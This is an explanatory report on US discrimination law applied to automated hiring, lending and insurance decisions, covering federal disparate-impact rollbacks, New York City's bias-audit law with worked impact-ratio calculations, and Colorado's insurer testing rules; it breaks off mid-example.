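# State and city laws on algorithmic discrimination in the United States, and whether they reach general-purpose AI models

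## Discrimination law and automated decisions

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an automated system results in unlawful different treatment of a protected group or an unlawful effect on one. American employers use software to sort résumés, lenders to approve and price loans, landlords to screen tenants, and insurers to set premiums. Since 2021, New York City and several states, including Colorado, California, Illinois, New Jersey and Texas, have adopted laws or rules that affect such systems. The older laws fit products that do one job, such as scoring job applicants. Companies can now use general-purpose models for the same work. These are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a company (the model provider) trains for many uses and offers to others. Whether the laws apply to the model provider depends partly on ideas in discrimination law that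 are decades older than the software.

### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids it. An applicant who alleges disparate treatment must prove that the characteristic motivated the employer. Software has no motives, so a court looks at the people who chose it and set it up. An employer that sets a résumé filter to reject graduates of women's colleges, in order to hire fewer women, commits disparate treatment even if the filter never receives a field marked "sex".

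A disparate impact claim, by contrast, challenges a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which the employer must justify because it may exclude more women than men. The Supreme Court read disparate impact liability into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both put black applicants and employees at a greater disadvantage. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court held the company liable because Title VII also covers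 practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991, and it is also used in fair housing and equal credit law, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes.

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the steps and their sources in the statute. Suppose, for example, that a logistics firm receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and its résumé filter passes 240 of the men and 100 of the women to a recruiter. The men's pass rate is 40% and the women's is 25%.

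The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and a mostly male workforce is not enough to show this. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about an Alaskan salmon cannery where white workers held most of the better jobs, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice. In this applicant's case, the practice is the filter and the evidence is the two pass rates. Regulators often divide the lower rate by the higher and treat a result below four-fifths as a warning sign; here the result is 0.625. Title VII relaxes the requirement to isolate a practice when the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, which could matter for a model that combines hundreds of features into one score.

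The burden then shifts to the employer, who must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the filter marks down applicants for gaps in employment, and gaps are more common among the women, the firm would want evidence that people with gaps do this job worse. That evidence typically comes from a validation study that compares applicants' scores with their later performance. Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", so much of the dispute is over how strong the evidence must be.

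If the firm succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the firm refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity. One such alternative might be the same filter without the gap penalty, if it picks workers who perform as well and passes 35% of the women. Looking for alternatives can be fairly easy with a statistical model, because a developer can retrain it on other features and compare the results. But this requires access to the model and the data, which a rejected applicant doesn't have.

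### Proxies and historical data

Duke Power's rule contained no mention of race. A statistical model can produce the same pattern without anybody having written a rule.

A vendor might train a filter on a firm's past applications, each labeled "hired" or "rejected". Training adjusts the weight on each feature of a résumé until the model's output matches those labels as closely as possible. If past managers preferred men, training gives weight to features that are more common among men, such as a sport, a fraternity or an unbroken run of jobs, because they improve the match. Such a feature is a proxy for a characteristic that the model never receives. Deleting the "sex" column changes little, because other features of the résumé together reveal much the same information, and when a developer deletes one proxy, the weight tends to move to others. In lending and insurance, a postal code can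 be a proxy for race because American housing is so segregated.

A model that predicts performance ratings reproduces any bias in the supervisors' ratings. Predictions also tend to be less accurate for groups that seldom appear in the data. Some proxies for protected traits also predict job performance. For example, years of experience may correlate with both sex and skill, and the dispute is then over whether the employer can justify using it.

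An employer using a general-purpose model can paste in a résumé and a job description and ask for a score out of ten, without training a model on its own records. Any link the model makes between competence and names, colleges or neighbourhoods then comes largely from the text and human feedback that the provider used in training, neither of which the employer can see.

### The supply chain

An automated hiring or lending decision usually involves several companies. A model provider trains the general model. A software vendor builds a hiring or lending product on it, writing the instructions, choosing the inputs and defining the scoring scale. An employer or lender buys the product, sets a cut-off and acts on the scores.

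| Party | What it holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, training methods, results of general bias tests | The job or loan in question, the cut-off, the applicants and what became of them |
| Software vendor | Instructions to the model, choice of inputs, scoring rules, scores across many customers | The provider's training data, customers' final decisions, often the applicants' race and sex |
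| Employer or lender | Its own settings, final decisions, later job performance or repayment, sometimes data by group | The training data and the way the model reaches a score |
| Applicant | The application and its outcome | Nearly everything else, often including the fact that software took part |

Measuring results by group requires linking scores to applicants' race and sex. An employer can do this if it asks applicants for those details on a voluntary form. Outside mortgages, federal rules generally bar lenders from asking, so analysts estimate race from names and addresses. A validation study needs both the vendor's scores and the employer's performance records. If the provider changes its model, pass rates can shift at a firm that has not changed its own settings.

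An employer can also do without a vendor by writing its own instructions and sending résumés directly to a provider's model. Statutes commonly divide these parties into developers, who build, sell or substantially modify a regulated system, and deployers, who use one to make or help make decisions about people. Each statute defines these roles differently, so a model provider may count as a developer under one statute and not be covered by another.

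### Federal law since April 2025

Title VII applies to a hiring decision whether the employer relies on a manager's hunch, a paper test or a language model. But no general federal rule requires an employer to test a screening tool for disparities before using it, or to tell applicants that it uses one. Credit law is a partial exception, because a lender that turns someone down must give its main reasons.

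The closest thing to a testing rule for hiring is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and call for records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. But an employer that never checks for adverse impact may face no consequence until somebody complains, and an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has little reason to complain.

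That gap is older than the present administration, and New York City and Colorado both legislated before it took office. Federal agencies have since given up much of their enforcement. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It told all agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability, gave the main civil-rights and consumer agencies 45 days to review pending cases that relied on it, and gave every agency 90 days to review existing consent judgments and injunctions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, from a coalition that opposes the policy, describes this last instruction as a push to have courts lift orders that the government had already won. Trump also directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal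 law overrides state disparate-impact laws, or whether those laws have other constitutional defects. An order in December 2025 dealt directly with state AI laws.

The fullest legal argument for the retreat is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel gave the EEOC on 9 June 2026. The office reasons that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable. A vendor that adjusts scores by race to even out pass rates also risks a finding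 of disparate treatment.

The office narrows each step of proof under Title VII's disparate-impact provision without calling the provision void. Plaintiffs would have to show, from the pleading stage on, that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would then need specific evidence of an available and equally effective alternative. Under this reading, employers could use tools such as aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores, according to the Justice Department's summary.

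The logistics firm could then probably defend the gap penalty without a validation study, by arguing that a steady work history suggests reliability. The applicant would be even worse off, because she would have to allege causation before she could get the filter's scores through discovery.

Employers do face pressure towards racial balancing, and New Haven gave in to it. But under the statute, an employer that proves business necessity wins unless the plaintiff can produce a better alternative, so Trump's order overstates the law when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The June opinion does not settle what courts will do. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, and that it binds only the EEOC.

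The agencies took most of their own steps in the second half of 2026. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines in November, effective January 2027, and to propose ending the record-keeping part separately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission was going to the White House for review. As of early December, there is no report of a final vote. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

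On 21 July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports by race and sex that larger private employers have filed every year since 1966. The EEOC has used these reports to guide its enforcement priorities and some of its investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports don't show the rates at which a hiring filter passes applicants from each group, but without them the EEOC would have one fewer way to decide where to look for discrimination.

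Other agencies have gone further. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

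In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over that and two related changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

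Job applicants can still sue because, as the National Law Review article points out, Title VII's disparate-impact framework remains in force for private plaintiffs and state agencies. Withdrawing the Guidelines may even hurt employers, who would still be liable but would lose the accepted method of proving a defence. Borrowers are in a weaker position than job applicants because Congress never wrote the three steps into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as it did into Title VII. Claims in both fields now depend more on private lawyers and the states, and applicants still have to find out that they have a claim.

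### Four legal tools

States and cities have four main tools for filling these gaps, and several laws combine them. The broadest is a duty of reasonable care, which requires a developer or deployer to take reasonable precautions against known or foreseeable discrimination. Colorado based its 2024 act on this duty but repealed the act before it took effect. The duty applies before anyone is harmed, but someone must eventually decide which precautions were reasonable. This is harder to judge for a provider that never sees an applicant than for the employer that rejects one.

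Testing and assessment rules are more concrete. New York City requires a bias audit, an independent calculation of how a hiring tool's results differ between demographic groups. An impact assessment is the deployer's written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. An audit can produce the figures a plaintiff needs at the first step of a disparate-impact case, if whoever must commission the audit can get the data.

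Disclosure rules may require a developer to tell its customers what a system is for and where it fails, and a deployer to tell applicants that it uses the system or why it rejected them. A company can disclose all of this and still discriminate, but applicants at least learn of a system or a reason they could challenge.

The oldest tool states have against algorithmic discrimination is liability after harm occurs. A state can apply its own discrimination law to automated decisions, extend that law from employers to vendors, and choose whether a plaintiff must prove discriminatory effects or intent. The choice between effects and intent matters most when a system relies on a proxy for a protected trait, because the discrimination may then occur without anyone at the provider, the vendor or the employer intending it.

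## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. It took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) did not begin enforcing it until 5 July, after revising its draft rules twice. An employer may not use a covered tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

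### Which tools count

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers the tool only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters generally fall outside the definition.

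DCWP defined "substantially assist" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer meets the test only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement. A broader reading could cover any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, objected in 2022 that the proposed rule was narrower than the definition the council had passed, but the final rule kept the three-part test.

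Small changes in a hiring process can therefore determine whether the law applies. Suppose a firm ranks applicants by a formula that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to a recruiter's rating and 30% to experience. The law covers the tool because the score has the largest weight. If the firm changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, it can argue that the tool is exempt because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, even though the score would still often determine who gets an interview.

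The rule also requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance, so it doesn't cover a filter that a manager has set to reject everyone without a driving licence. Software that only translates or transcribes what an applicant submits is also excluded.

DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law applies at any stage of screening, including an early sift of résumés. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific position or whom the employer is considering for promotion. An employer therefore doesn't need an audit to use the same software to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with one. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

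### What employers must do

The duties fall on employers and employment agencies. DCWP states in its FAQ that the vendor of a tool is not responsible for the audit. A vendor may commission one and share it with customers, but each customer must make sure a valid audit exists. The provider of a general-purpose model that runs inside the vendor's product has no duty under this law either.

The law makes employers responsible for the audit partly because the city's authority is limited. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that New York can regulate employers within its jurisdiction but not software developers based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools, however, so they may need the vendor's help to carry out the audit.

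An auditor is not independent if it has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer must post the audit's date, a description of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio. It must also post the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must keep this summary, or a link to it, in the employment section of its website for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so comparing employers requires searching their sites one at a time.

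Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough, so a candidate who reads only the job advertisement may never see it. Candidates can request an alternative, but DCWP's rule does not require the employer to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates candidates' rights when it describes a right to "opt out".

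The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. DCWP's penalty schedule starts at $375, according to Gibson Dunn (2023). Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and failing to give notice is also a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, a year without an audit could cost $547,500, which Wright and colleagues treat as the theoretical maximum. They note that the law does not specify whether the city should count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. If it counted every applicant who received no notice, the total could be much higher.

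Job seekers can't sue under Local Law 144, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. DCWP enforces the audit and notice requirements and refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### Working out the impact ratio

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women, and selects 120 of the men and 63 of the women for interview. The selection rates are:

- men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
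- women: 63 ÷ 300 = 21%

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For women it is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, and for men it is 1.00.

The women's ratio is below the 0.80 threshold of the federal four-fifths rule. The tool would have had to select 72 women, nine more than it did, to reach that threshold. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and one weakness is that the ratio doesn't reflect sample size. If a tool selected 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women, the ratio would be 0.67, slightly worse than in the larger example, but a gap like that would often arise by chance in so small a group. In the larger example, chance alone would produce so wide a gap less than 1% of the time.

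New York's law sets no pass mark and requires no particular action in response to an audit, so the employer in the example can publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool. The employer could still be liable under federal, state or city discrimination law. The audit would not be a defence, because the required calculations don't show whether the tool predicts job performance.

DCWP modelled its calculation on the federal Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC plans to withdraw. The city's formula would still apply because it is written into the city's own rule. The demographic categories are less secure because Local Law 144 defines them as those employers must include in their workforce reports to the EEOC, and the EEOC has proposed to end those reports. If it does, the city may need to write its own list.

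The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures matter because a tool can treat men and women similarly overall while it disadvantages, say, black men. DCWP illustrates this in its rule with an invented audit of a résumé screener. The women's impact ratio is 0.979 and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. The combined categories show wider gaps, as this selection from them illustrates:

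| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Many tools score applicants, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In DCWP's example of a tool that rates "culture fit", 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

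This method can miss a disparity among the highest scores. If 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 scorers, and 32 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. The audit required for a scoring tool would not have to include the ratio of actual interview rates.

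### Missing, small and pooled data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has assessed real candidates. Many of those candidates will not have stated their sex or race. DCWP bars auditors from inferring either from names or other information, so auditors leave these candidates out of the ratios and report how many there were.

The omission can change the result. If the applicants included another 100 people of unknown sex in addition to the 400 men and 300 women, and the tool selected ten of them, the published impact ratio for women would still be 0.70. The true ratio would be 0.61 if all 100 were women, and 0.81, just above the four-fifths line, if all 100 were men.

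Impact ratios can also change sharply with a single selection when a group is small. In DCWP's résumé example, the ratio for Native American women is based on 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have risen from 0.789 to about 0.90. The rule allows an auditor to leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but the auditor must give a reason and still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids drawing conclusions from very few people, but in the same example it would remove the only ratio below 0.80.

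Employers with too few records can pool their data with other employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups, but can hide a disparity at a single firm. Suppose one firm has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the tool passes 40 of the men and 20 of the women. Its ratio is 0.50. Nine other firms have 900 applicants of each sex between them, and the tool passes 360 men and 360 women. The pooled rates are 40% for men and 38% for women, and all ten firms can publish a ratio of 0.95.

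DCWP does not require firms that pool their data for an audit to have used the tool for the same type of position, even though it might work differently for warehouse staff and accountants. Pooling can also create a disparity that no single firm has, if women apply more often to the firms that reject most applicants.

When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data. It also lets an employer limit the historical data to one region or period, although the summary should explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore follow the rules and still produce different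 ratios for the same tool.

Practitioners have run into these problems too. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software built at the audit firm Eticas.ai to run the required tests. It reports serious problems with the data, the choice of metrics and the inclusion of demographic groups. Automation made the calculations easier but couldn't supply missing records.

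### What researchers found

The largest check of employers took place about five months after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for evidence that 391 employers were complying. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, about 5% and 3% of the sample. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

These rates measure visible compliance, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the rate of violation. If the students found no audit, the employer might not have used a covered tool, or might still have been looking for an auditor, since the industry was new. It might have posted the audit on a page the students didn't find, or sent its notices by email, as the rule allows. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an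 outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) later described the 391 as "covered employers", but the students couldn't establish that the law covered them all.

Publishing the audits was supposed to help candidates avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to choose fairer ones. Consumer Reports, which took part in the research, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Even a candidate who finds an audit may have to apply anyway if she needs the job.

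Interviews help explain the low numbers. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, as part of a late-2023 project by two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They reported that the definition had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the participants had seen negotiations and decisions that don't appear on employers' websites.

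Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, started from the published documents instead. They collected 116 audits, far more than the students had found, and judged them to be incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias. The larger count does not show that compliance improved, because the two groups searched in different ways and nobody knows how many audits should exist. The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida also calls the audits incomplete, partly because the requirement covers only some types of automated tool.

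An overall ratio can conceal disparities within particular kinds of jobs. *Applied and Filtered* examines Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in shortlisting, the impact ratio between the sexes was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The paper argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have missed both disparities. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the New York rule would require an audit of a tool that produced the shortlists, though the auditor would not have to separate the results by salary or working hours.

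### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that concluded the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received very few complaints about hiring tools and had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked.

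The auditors tested that system by calling 311, the city's public information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because many candidates would not have known they had anything to report, and some who tried to report it would have failed.

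The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies that had published audits. DCWP had identified one problem. The staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. DCWP has not confirmed the 17 potential violations, but the difference in findings suggests that its reviewers were not checking closely.

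DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, more technical advice and closer reviews of audits, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, but said it might review some.

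DCWP's refusal to investigate without a complaint is the most consequential part of its reply. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it does. The text of the law supports the auditors, since its penalty and enforcement sections do not require a complaint before DCWP can act. Without proactive checks, an employer that publishes nothing is less likely to attract attention than one that publishes a flawed audit.

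### Evasion or exemption

The two main possible explanations for the shortage of published audits are that employers are ignoring a law that covers them, or that they have lawfully concluded that their tools fall outside its definition.

There are good reasons to suspect evasion. Until the Comptroller's review, an employer that did nothing ran little risk of detection, and its first fine could be no more than $500. But publishing a low impact ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case worth far more than the city's penalties. Wright and colleagues suggest that this gives employers an incentive to avoid learning, or at least revealing, how their tools affect different groups. The first audits contained almost no ratios below 0.8, which fits this explanation because employers with bad results would be the most likely to withhold them. It is also possible that vendors adjusted their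 tools to meet the four-fifths rule, or that pooled data hid disparities at particular firms.

Some employers may be lawfully exempt under the terms of the rule. Wright and colleagues found no vendor that offered to replace human judgement in hiring completely, so coverage usually depends on how much weight the employer gives to a score. An employer that treats the score as one of several factors, and not the heaviest, does not need an audit, so two employers using the same product can have different legal obligations. Interviews by Groves and colleagues also support this explanation, though a company that considers itself exempt may be wrong and has an interest in reaching that conclusion. Some employers may also have stopped using the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* suggests.

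The available data can't distinguish between these explanations because firms' websites don't show how recruiters use the scores. A firm may describe its software as advisory while its recruiters open only the 50 highest-ranked applications out of 2,000. That firm has in effect rejected the other 1,950 applicants on their scores alone, so it probably needs an audit. A second firm with the same software may have recruiters read every application. Neither firm would have an audit on its website, and the law doesn't require either to register its tool or explain publicly why it considers the tool exempt.

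The Comptroller's findings don't resolve the question, because all 32 companies in the sample had published audits. They show that some employers that accepted that the law applied to them may have complied badly, but they reveal little about employers that published nothing. DCWP's statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance doesn't resolve the question either, because the agency had hardly looked. Both explanations are probably true of some employers, but nobody has the figures to show how many fit each one.

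To find out, an investigator would have to choose employers whether or not they had posted an audit, identify the tools they use, and compare their written procedures with system logs and recruiters' accounts. DCWP is better equipped to do this than it was during the period the Comptroller examined. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the agency's budget and staff, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

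None of this changed the definition of a covered tool or the required calculations. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, but much of his agency's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions. DCWP's page on hiring tools was out of date in August 2026, still stating that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

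Connecticut has borrowed parts of New York's approach. Cunningham and Witt report that its new law, effective 1 October 2027, applies to a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. This appears to leave employers less room to claim an exemption than in New York, where the law generally covers a tool only if its score outweighs every other criterion. Connecticut will require employers to give applicants and employees written notice of the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. It won't require a bias audit or other bias testing, but courts may consider evidence of such testing when they decide a discrimination claim.

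## Required bias testing in insurance and lending

Colorado supervises insurers' algorithms more closely than New York City supervises hiring software, and insurers there now report each year on how they manage their models. In 2021 the legislature also ordered a rule on bias testing, the central part of the state's plan, but the Division of Insurance had not adopted it by June 2026. In lending, Massachusetts used ordinary consumer and discrimination law in July 2025 against a student lender that had allegedly failed to test its models.

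### Colorado's standard for insurers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, signed in July 2021, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It covers marketing, pricing, claims and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). It mainly targets external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and court records, which insurers use to supplement traditional information such as medical history.

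Under the act, an insurer can discriminate unfairly without intending to. This happens when the insurer uses external data, or a model built on such data, that correlates with a protected characteristic and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. To count as unfair discrimination, the outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

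Suppose a car insurer uses a model to set premiums and charges one group an average of $1,200 a year and another $1,000. If the groups' average claims are $900 and $750, the insurer pays out 75% of premiums for both groups, and the higher price reflects higher losses. If average claims are $750 for both groups, the first group pays $200 more for the same risk, and the insurer would struggle to defend the model.

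This comparison with losses serves the same purpose as business necessity in employment law. But the insurer doesn't have to show that it needs a variable, and under the definition a consumer can't win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Governance and reports

The Colorado Division of Insurance began with rules on management in Regulation 10-1-1, which took effect for individual life insurance on 14 November 2023. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division extended the regulation to private car insurance and health benefit plans on 20 August 2025, effective 15 October.

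The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires an insurer's board, or a board committee, to oversee the use of external data and models. The insurer must keep an inventory of every external data source and model, including its version, purpose and outputs, and explain any material change. It must also monitor models for changes in performance over time (drift). When a model contributes to an adverse decision, the insurer's complaints process must give the consumer enough information to respond. If a health insurer uses a model to help decide whether to deny or modify a treatment authorisation request, a health-care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision.

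The regulation is narrower than the act because it requires insurers to look only for discrimination by race. A proposed amendment would have removed that limit, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance*, but the Division kept it in the final text. The act also forbids unfair discrimination by sex or disability, but the regulation doesn't require insurers to have a system for finding it.

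Life insurers have had to file a compliance report every December since 2024. Car and health insurers had to file a progress report in December 2025 and their first full report in July 2026. A report can be at most ten pages, and an officer must attest that the insurer complies. An insurer that can't attest to this must submit a plan to correct the problem. The Division can impose civil penalties, order an insurer to stop a practice, or suspend or revoke its licence.

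### The draft test for life insurers

Under Regulation 10-1-1, insurers must also describe the bias tests that the Division requires. The Division released a draft of those tests for life insurers on 27 September 2023 and took comments until 26 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023).

The act doesn't require insurers to ask applicants about their race, so the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would require them to estimate it using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). This method combines a person's first name, surname and location with population data to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. New York City bars its auditors from making this kind of inference.

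The calculation is easiest to follow with only two groups. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, so the odds that she is Black start at 2 to 3. Her first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, which doubles the odds. Her neighbourhood is home to 1.5 times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population, which multiplies them by 1.5:

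(2 ÷ 3) × 2 × 1.5 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The multiplication assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

The insurer would then compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. It would use a regression, a statistical model that can control for the type and size of policy, age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer would test further only if a difference was statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and at least five percentage points.

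Suppose an insurer approves 1,800 of 2,000 white applicants and 415 of 500 Black applicants, and the regression leaves the gap unchanged:

- white applicants: 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 90%
- Black applicants: 415 ÷ 500 = 83%

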